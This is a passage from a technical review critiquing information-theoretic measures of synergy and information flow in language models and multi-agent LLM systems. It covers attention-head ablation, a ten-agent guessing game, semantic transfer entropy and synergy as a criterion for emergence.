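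Cagnetta and Acevedo's study of real text provides some evidence against this explanation, because persistence in the residual stream levelled off in the second half of the network and did not peak in the middle. But they measured whole vectors in the stream, and the norms of head outputs could behave differently.

The surrogate test suggested earlier, which takes the two heads' norms from different prompts, could help decide whether the peak depends on interaction between the heads. It keeps each head's persistence but removes any interaction. If the middle layers still scored highest, persistence and shared trends would be enough to produce the peak. The paper describes no such test.

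Using tokens as time steps creates the opposite problem, because real combination can go undetected. Within the single time step in which a model computes one token, a head in layer 20 can use what a head in layer 10 has just written. Suppose heads A and B receive new random bits at every token, and head C immediately computes their XOR. The norms at one token then carry no information about the norms at the next, so every pair has a persistent synergy of 0, although C combines two inputs at every token.

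The analysis also covers only pairs of heads and ignores the direction of each head's output. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification. They also list the omission of MLP blocks as a limitation, although the DeepSeek experts are a partial exception.

It is also unclear which redundancy rule they used. The methods section gives the I_min formula, but Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe the same analysis as using MMI. Rosas is an author of both papers. Anyone reproducing the numbers would need to know which rule was used, but the objection about independent memories applies either way, since both rules have the copy problem.

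### Ablation and the position of the heads

The strongest part of the study is its interventions on the models. In the first, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off heads one after another, starting with those with the highest synergy-redundancy rank, and compared this with switching them off in five random orders.

They measured the effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the intact and ablated models give every next token the same probability and grows as their probabilities move further apart. For example, if the intact model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the ablated model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.28 bits. Both models received the text the intact model generated, so an early difference in wording could not build up into a larger one.

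In all four models tested, ablating components in order of synergy changed the predictions more than ablating them at random. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, these components were experts. The paper shows the size of the difference only in graphs.

The second experiment measured accuracy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The team added random noise to the weights of the 25% of heads with the highest rank. Accuracy fell much more than when they added noise to random heads, and noise in the redundant core had the smallest effect.

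These results show that the selected heads matter, but not that synergy is the reason, since neither experiment appears to control for layer position. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, the redundant ones mostly near the first and last layers, and the random ones come from all layers. Any property that makes the middle layers important would give the same ranking.

The concentration of the damage also confounds the comparison with random heads. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, 25% is 256 heads. If the synergistic heads were clustered as tightly as possible, damaging them would disrupt every head in eight layers. Damaging 256 random heads would disrupt about eight in each layer and leave the other 24 to compensate. Concentration doesn't explain the difference between the synergistic heads and the redundant core, which is also clustered, but their different positions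 in the network could.

A better control would remove the same number of heads from every layer, choosing the most synergistic in one run and the least synergistic in another. It should also match the heads by the typical size of their outputs, because removing a head with large outputs is likely to do more damage. If the difference in damage between the runs remained, it would be much better evidence that synergy explains it.

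Studies disagree about whether the middle layers are especially important. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite several in which researchers removed middle layers with little loss of performance, and others that found these layers important for generalisation. They suggest that the first group used tasks that didn't require much integration. This is plausible, but their own KL test included prompts as simple as correcting "He go to school every day". They report the average over all prompts, so it isn't clear whether the core mattered more for the harder ones.

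Riedl and Rosas go further and call the core causally necessary for capabilities that demand integration. To support that, an experiment would have to show that damaging the core has a larger effect on tasks that need integration than on equally difficult tasks that don't. A drop in accuracy on mathematics problems doesn't show that difference.

### Training half of the heads

Another experiment tested whether the synergistic heads are the best ones to train. In each run, the team updated only half of the attention heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics. They trained the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half, with five runs of each.

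They used two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own solutions and gets a reward for good ones. Each reinforcement learning run had 5,000 steps, with eight attempted solutions per step.

| Comparison on MATH | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Synergistic half against random half | No significant difference | Synergistic better, g ≈ 1.4 |
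| Synergistic half against redundant half | No significant difference | Synergistic better, g ≈ 5.0 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs, with a correction for small samples. A large g means the runs separate cleanly, but not necessarily that the gain was large. If runs with the same set-up typically differ by 0.2 percentage points, a difference of one point gives a g of about 5. With five runs per group, a standard approximation puts the 95% range for a g of 1.4 at roughly 0 to 2.8, so the advantage over random heads is only just distinguishable from chance. The advantage over redundant heads is much clearer.

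Layer position could also explain this pattern. Training the redundant half mostly changes the early and late layers, while training a random half changes every layer. If reinforcement learning works best when it can adjust the middle layers, the redundant half would do worst and the random half would fall in between, even if synergy played no role. A simple test would be to train a model's middle layers without regard to synergy.

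Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain the contrast between the two methods by citing earlier work in which supervised training led models to memorise and reinforcement learning led them to generalise. On this view, a model can memorise facts anywhere, while generalisation depends on the core. But supervised training used OpenMathInstruct-2, a collection of worked solutions, and reinforcement learning used the MATH training problems, so the difference may come from the data as much as the method. With five runs per group, the lack of a significant difference under supervised training also doesn't rule out a moderate one.

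The evaluation adds some uncertainty because the team reported the best of six checkpoints for each reinforcement learning run, judged on the same benchmark used for the comparison. This makes all the scores somewhat too high, but it probably doesn't explain the result, since the team used the same method for all three groups.

The authors also note that they tested only fine-tuning, so it remains unknown whether updating synergistic heads would speed up training from scratch. They would also like to repeat the analysis on standard benchmarks, because they wrote the prompts themselves.

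### Robustness and replication

Riedl and Rosas accept that theory doesn't determine the choice of parts, target, time scale or redundancy rule, and they recommend testing whether a result survives different choices. They cite the synergistic core as a result that holds at more than one scale, because it appeared with both heads and experts. But the expert result comes from DeepSeek V2 Lite and the head results come from other models, so the study did not measure the same network at two scales. Finding the peak in one model with heads, experts and whole layers as the units would be more convincing.

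Their paper restates the findings and reports no new measurements of the core, so it isn't a replication. An independent team could start with the surrogate and layer-matched tests, which require only modest changes to the original procedure and no new theory.

Riedl and Rosas also conjecture that networks in training rely on redundancy while they memorise and shift abruptly to synergy when they begin to generalise, as in grokking. They cite one earlier study as partial support. Ehrlich and colleagues' results fit this poorly. In their ordinary digit networks, which did generalise, information about the label became available from fewer neurons during training. In the networks trained on random labels, which had nothing to generalise, complexity peaked during memorisation. But these tasks differ from the ones that usually produce grokking, so the results don't refute the conjecture.

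### Falling complexity and a peak in the middle

In the image classifiers, complexity fell from layer to layer, while in the language models the synergy score rose until about halfway and then fell. Both findings could be true of the same network, because Ehrlich and colleagues measured complexity only in layers near the output. If it had risen in earlier layers and then fallen, they would have seen only the fall. Proca and colleagues' preliminary result, with the most synergy at the first layer, suggests that small networks may have no early rise, but the experiment did not control for layer size.

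The two measures also quantify different things. Representational complexity concerns how many neurons in one layer are needed to read the correct label at one moment. The language-model score uses no label and concerns how well the norms of two heads, which can be in different layers, jointly predict their own values at the next token.

A single language model could therefore show both patterns. If its early layers represent the current token, its middle layers the topic, and its late layers the next token, then persistence would be highest in the middle layers, because topics last longer than tokens. Representational complexity would still fall from each layer to the next if each layer made the next token readable from fewer neurons.

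Checking this would require computing both measures on the same model, with the next token as the label for representational complexity. A full decomposition would be impossible for layers with thousands of neurons, and the bounds for merged neurons would be too wide. A more realistic start would be a small transformer with very narrow layers and quantised activations, trained on artificial text with known topics.

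## Information flow and synergy between interacting agents

The components can also be whole AI agents that send each other messages. An experimenter can read every message, delete or replace it, and rerun the receiving agent from the same point.

Agents are harder to study than neurons in some ways. A conversation may last only ten or twenty turns, and nearly every message is unique, so we learn nothing from counting how often one message follows another. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) notes that few people have used information theory to design multi-agent systems.

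Agents often run on the same base model and start from the same prompt, so they may write similar things without communicating. If an experimenter pools runs with different prompts, the prompt becomes a hidden common cause, and agents that never communicate appear to share information. Agents that learn during a run can also show false information transfer because their behaviour drifts.

Agreement between agents is also hard to interpret. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) points out that falling entropy in agents' outputs can mean either a valid consensus or a loss of information.

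### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in a game where agents exchange no messages. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round, every agent learns only whether the total was too high or too low. The agents don't know what the others guessed or how many others there are.

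Identical strategies usually fail. If the target is 253, ten equal guesses can add up to 250 or 260 but never 253, so the agents have to start behaving differently from one another.

The main experiment ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer. The theory-of-mind (ToM) prompt gave each agent a character and told it to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

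Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess and sorted the results into two levels, high and low. If Xₖ is agent k's level and V is the group's total error, also reduced to two levels, the three tests are:

- **Pairwise test:** the synergy that two agents' current levels have about their joint next levels. Each group's score is the median over its 45 pairs. The main analysis used the I_min redundancy rule.
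- **Macro-signal test:** I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next). A positive score means that the group's error predicts its own next value better than the agents' separate predictions add up to.
- **Triplet test:** I₃, the information three agents' current levels give about the next group error, and G₃, which is I₃ minus the information from the best pair among the three.

A negative score on the macro-signal test doesn't rule out synergy, because the test subtracts redundant information once for every agent that carries it. If all ten agents always made the same guess, and that guess gave 0.5 bits about the next error, the score would be 0.5 − 5 = −4.5 bits.

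Riedl compared the scores with two kinds of surrogate data. A row shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round, which keeps the round's total but mixes up which agent made which guess. A column shuffle changes the timing of the guesses. For many of the results, he removed each agent's straight-line trend and subtracted the median score of the column-shuffled data.

### What the groups did

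The success rate did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The other results did:

| | Plain | Persona | ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups individually significant on the pairwise test | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Macro-signal score above 0, all groups | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| I₃ above 0, all groups | p = 0.974 | p = 0.846 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| G₃ | Slightly positive | About 0 | About 0 |

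In a separate statistical model, agents differed from each other more consistently when they had personas, and most consistently with the ToM prompt. Riedl concludes that groups in all three conditions can have synergy, but that only the ToM groups combined distinct roles with a shared direction. Even in the ToM groups, three agents predicted the group's error no better than the best pair did.

The macro-signal result is weaker than its p-values suggest. Only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Riedl combined the groups with Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, and got a joint value below 10⁻¹⁶ in each condition. A joint value that low can come from many moderately low p-values or from a single one recorded as exactly 0. For 200 groups, a geometric mean of 0.18 is enough, where chance would give 0.37. The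 joint result may be correct, but it doesn't identify any particular group as emergent.

Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). Each additional unit of redundancy multiplied the odds ratio for synergy by about 1.27 (e^0.24). Riedl calculated both from the first ten rounds, because groups that fail have more time to develop synergy. About 23% of groups finished before then, and he reweighted the remaining groups to compensate.

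This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody randomised synergy itself. The estimated effect of the ToM prompt on success through synergy was 0.034, with a 95% range from about 0 to 0.07, and the prompt did not significantly raise success overall. Riedl also ran 100 groups per condition with each of four other models. The ToM prompt did better than the persona prompt only with Llama 3.1 70B, by 61% to 59%. With Qwen3 it did worse, at 58% against 71%. Qwen3 agents tended to get stuck in reasoning loops when the feedback seemed contradictory, until Riedl added an instruction to repeat the last guess.

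### Would unrelated agents pass?

Since the agents exchanged no messages, they could influence each other only through the feedback, which carries at most one bit per round. The feedback is also a common driver, because all ten agents receive it at the same time.

Synergy can also appear when agents persist independently, because I_min has the copy problem. If two unrelated agents each keep their level from one round to the next with probability 0.9, the pairwise test gives 0.53 bits of synergy. Whether the column shuffle removes this synergy depends on how Riedl carried it out, and the paper describes the shuffle in two ways.

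According to the main text, the shuffle shifts series in time and preserves each agent's own dynamics. If every agent's series moves by a different amount, the surrogates also have 0.53 bits, and the corrected score is zero, as it should be. According to the appendix, the shuffle instead cuts the rounds into short blocks and reorders them for all agents together. With blocks of two rounds, only about half of the original transitions remain. The surrogates then have 0.14 bits, which leaves a corrected score of 0.39 bits for two independent agents. The row shuffle doesn't help, because it mixes up the agents and so destroys their persistence.

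The macro-signal test has a similar weakness. Suppose ten independent agents make normally distributed guesses, each with a correlation of 0.8 from one round to the next. The total of their guesses gives 0.74 bits of information about its next value, while the agents' separate contributions add up to 0.48 bits, so the score is 0.26 bits. This is synergy in a narrow sense, but it arises because the experimenter adds up the guesses. Shifting each agent separately and recalculating the total would remove it, but reordering blocks of rounds jointly would not.

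Riedl's strictest control simulates agents that follow binary search mechanically and analyses only how the real agents depart from binary search. This removes behaviour that comes from all the agents applying the same rule to the same feedback. It doesn't remove all persistence, since an agent may depart from binary search for several rounds in a row.

On the pairwise test with three levels instead of two, only the ToM groups passed this control (p = 0.025). When Riedl removed straight-line trends instead, only the ToM groups failed (p = 0.991). He takes the first result as evidence of real complementarity and attributes the second to sparse data. He could be right, but a finding that reverses with the choice of baseline is weak evidence. The data are certainly sparse, since even with two levels a pair of agents has 16 combinations of current and next states, and a group that finishes in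 15 rounds provides only 14 transitions.

A more direct control would pair agents from different groups that had the same prompt and, if possible, the same target, much as the earlier test pairs series from separate recordings. This would preserve the agents' responses to feedback as well as their persistence. It could use the existing 200 groups per condition, without new games.

### Transfer entropy from the text of messages

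Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, developed measures for actual messages. Semantic transfer entropy (STE) is the amount by which Y's earlier messages improve a language model's prediction of X's next message:

STE(Y→X) = average of log₂ p(X's next message | X's past, Y's past, others' past) − log₂ p(X's next message | X's past, others' past)

They divide this by the number of tokens in the message. The method doesn't need repeated messages, because a language model can assign a probability to text it has never seen. For the second term, they block attention from X's next message to Y's recent messages and leave the rest of the conversation in place.

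| Conversations | Comparison | STE, bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 debates written by GPT-5-nano | Flexible speaker as source; rigid speaker as source | 0.52; 0.46 |
| 300 human conversations about giving to charity | Persuader to potential donor; the reverse | 1.70; 0.05 |
| 133 therapy sessions | Therapist to client in low-quality sessions; in high-quality sessions | 1.62; 0.76 |

All three differences were in the same direction with two other language models. The persuader's influence on the conversation, as measured by STE, was unrelated to whether the other person donated.

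None of these conversations has a known transfer entropy, so the comparisons show that STE responds to differences between conversations but not that its values are correct. The values may be wrong because hiding a message is different from not knowing what it was. The second term should average over all the messages Y might have sent. Suppose X has to repeat a yes-or-no answer from Y, and both answers are equally likely. The true transfer is 1 bit. But with Y's message hidden, the model may assign most of the probability to X complaining that no answer arrived, and only 1/1,024 to "yes". STE for the whole message would then be 10 bits.

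With AI agents, an experimenter can avoid this problem by rerunning Y many times, giving X each alternative message, and averaging the probabilities of X's actual reply. If X runs on an open model, these probabilities can come from X itself instead of an outside model.

The method can also make STE too low. X's own earlier messages stay visible, and the language model processed them with Y's messages in view, so its internal representation of them may still contain information about what Y wrote.

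### Synergy between two texts

Semantic partial information decomposition, from the same paper, treats two texts as sources and a third as the target, and uses the minimum mutual information (MMI) rule. Goodall and colleagues first checked the code on small transformers trained on logic gates, where it correctly found mostly synergy for XOR and mostly redundancy for copies. They then applied it to 325 claims from student essays, each with two supporting premises. For the essays, they deleted a premise from the input instead of blocking attention to it.

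On average, the premises had 0.63 bits per token of redundancy and 0.32 of synergy. When the team replaced them with premises from other essays, redundancy fell to 0.12, as expected, but synergy rose to 0.51. Goodall and colleagues explain that when neither premise is informative alone, MMI counts any information they provide together as synergy.

The handling of negative values probably contributes too. The published examples imply that the team set negative redundancy to zero, in which case a premise that makes the claim less likely adds to the synergy. In the example with the most synergy, one premise provides −0.78 bits per token of information about the claim, the other provides 0.30, and together they provide 2.13. The reported synergy is 2.61 bits, more than the two premises provide together. The redundancy result is therefore much more credible than the synergy result.

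The paper also compares deleting premises with blocking attention to them. Blocking raised every information value by more than 5 bits per token and changed the average synergy from +0.32 to −0.09. Goodall and colleagues attribute this to the hidden text, which shifts the position of the claim. They say STE can't have this problem because its two conditions have the same length. But by their own description, the blocked versions of the essays also all had the same length, so a constant shift should cancel out.

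A more likely cause is that the language model predicts very badly when the claim can't attend to any earlier text. Many language models attend heavily to the first few tokens of their input, whatever those tokens are, and work poorly without them. If the persuader usually spoke first, hiding the persuader's messages would sometimes have blocked those tokens, while hiding the donor's messages would not. This could explain part of the 34-fold difference in the charity conversations. Adding a neutral opening sentence to each conversation and never hiding it would test this.

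### From messages to actions

A message may be informative without changing what its receiver does. Dubnov (2026), in *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction*, therefore measures information about the receiver's next action. He trains two networks to predict that action, one from the receiver's recent context and the other from the context and the messages:

Action-directed gain = average of log₂ p₁(action | context, messages) − log₂ p₀(action | context), on new data

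This is a form of transfer entropy that uses only a short window of the past. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) relates such finite-window measures to directed information, which conditions on the whole past.

As a check, Dubnov gives the second network messages from the wrong moments and measures how much worse it predicts. The same trained network is used with the right and wrong messages, so the difference can't come from one network having trained better than another.

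He tested the measure on a simulated walker with four limbs, not on language agents. In one version, each limb received a reading of its own force, and in the second, it received readings from the other three limbs. When one limb failed and a central correction signal was lost, the walker's average distance from its intended path late in the run was 2.40 when limbs received their own readings and 1.61 when they received the others'. The action-directed gain was 0.20 ± 0.16 bits per action with the limbs' own readings and 2.28 ± 2.32 with the others'.

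The uncertainty in the larger gain from retraining the predictors with different random seeds is as big as the gain. The measurement also has a problem familiar from deterministic networks, because the published controller calculates each command as a fixed function of local inputs and messages. A perfect predictor with access to all of them could reach an infinite gain, so the 2.28 bits depend on the precision of the predictors as well as on the messages.

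When Dubnov predicted the later path error instead of the next action, the others' readings gave no stable advantage. He suggests that by then the walker's state, the central signal and the other limbs already account for most of what the message changed. The same could happen with language agents, since a message can change the next reply without changing the final answer.

Researchers can also run a simpler test on language agents by removing messages. In *Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored how strongly an agent's output depended on each part of its input. The score comes from research on hallucination and isn't measured in bits. Their system correctly answered 11 of 52 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that use tools. Removing all the web search output reduced this to 8, as did removing only the high-scoring evidence,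 while removing the low-scoring evidence did not change the number. This is consistent with the score identifying the evidence that mattered, but the difference is only three questions.

In another experiment, eight "expert" agents sent answers to a critic. The critic's output depended more on the expert whose field matched the question than on the others. The experts were all the same model with different role prompts, so the critic may have responded to how relevant each answer looked rather than to differences in the experts' knowledge.

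### Synergy as a criterion for emergence

Riedl and Rosas argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. People describe a group as "more than the sum of its parts" for many reasons, and nobody can compare or refute these claims without a common definition. They require synergy because, in a partial information decomposition, it is the only information that belongs to the whole and not to any single part.

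Riedl and Rosas don't always require a full decomposition, because it can be enough to show that redundant and unique information can't explain a result. Their example is a study in which people answered questions with and without help from an AI. People did better with help even on questions the AI could not solve alone. Riedl and Rosas reason that the AI has no unique information about these questions, and that redundancy is also close to zero when a question is hard for the person, so most of the improvement must be synergy.

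This reasoning has a gap. If the AI's variable records only whether its own answer is right, it is constant on these questions, so it can't contribute synergy either. If the variable is the full text of the AI's advice, the text can be informative even when its final answer is wrong, for example, if it contains a useful first step.

A more general objection is that synergy doesn't require interaction. Suppose two agents independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time. Each answer gives 0.28 bits of information about the truth, and the two together give 0.46. Under both MMI and Bertschinger and colleagues' rule, 0.18 bits of this is synergy. If positive synergy were sufficient for emergence, these two agents would form an emergent system without ever interacting. Riedl and Rosas partly address this by asking researchers to rule out explanations other than interaction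 with null models, and to support claims about mechanisms with ablation or model comparison, but this makes synergy only one part of the evidence.

Even as a necessary condition, the criterion depends on how the system is divided into parts and which redundancy rule is used, and the theory leaves both choices open. For example, combining the two inputs of an XOR into one part makes the synergy disappear. Riedl and Rosas recommend checking the result with a second redundancy rule from a different family. Riedl's check used MMI alongside I_min, but both have the copy problem, so they can produce the same error.

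The guessing game also shows how hard the criterion is to apply. Riedl describes the ToM groups as the most integrated, yet they were the least likely to have significant pairwise synergy. He argues that this is because successful coordination also needs redundancy, so that agents pursue the same goal. This is reasonable, but it means more synergy doesn't make a group more of a collective.

### A relay, a memory keeper and a combiner

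A small group with known roles shows how these measures behave. Three agents send one bit per turn:

- The relay receives a new random bit each turn and sends it on the next turn.
- The memory keeper receives one bit at the start of the run and sends it every turn.
- The combiner sends the XOR of the bits that the relay and the keeper sent on the previous turn.

The table gives exact values in bits, calculated using one past turn. In the first column, the keeper's bit is random in each run, and the experimenter pools many runs. In the second, the keeper has the same bit in every run, as might happen with a shared prompt. A single long run would give the same values as the second column.

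| Measure | Keeper's bit varies | Keeper's bit is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Active information storage, keeper | 1 | 0 |
| Active information storage, relay and combiner | 0 | 0 |
| Transfer entropy, relay to combiner | 0 | 1 |
| Transfer entropy, keeper to combiner | 0 | 0 |
| Synergy of relay and keeper about the combiner | 1 | 0 |

The agents do the same thing in both columns. When the keeper's bit is fixed, the keeper's memory has no measurable storage, and the combiner appears only to copy or reverse the relay's bit.

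The result also depends on history length. If the keeper's bit varies and the calculation includes two past turns of the relay, transfer entropy from relay to combiner rises from 0 to 1 bit. The combiner's last output and the relay's earlier bit together reveal the keeper's bit, so the keeper's contribution appears to come from the relay.

Riedl's pairwise test gives zero synergy for all three pairs, even though the combiner merges two messages every turn. The test's target is the next states of the same two agents, so for the relay and the keeper it leaves out the combiner's output. Two memory keepers that never communicate, each with its own random bit, would score 1 bit on this test.

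An experimenter can identify the roles in both columns by changing the messages. If the experimenter flips the relay's message on one turn, only the combiner's next output flips. Flipping the keeper's message once has the same effect, but flipping the bit in its memory flips every later output. Flipping both messages on the same turn leaves the combiner's output unchanged, as expected for an XOR. With real language agents, the experimenter would have to repeat each change many times, because the replies also vary at random.
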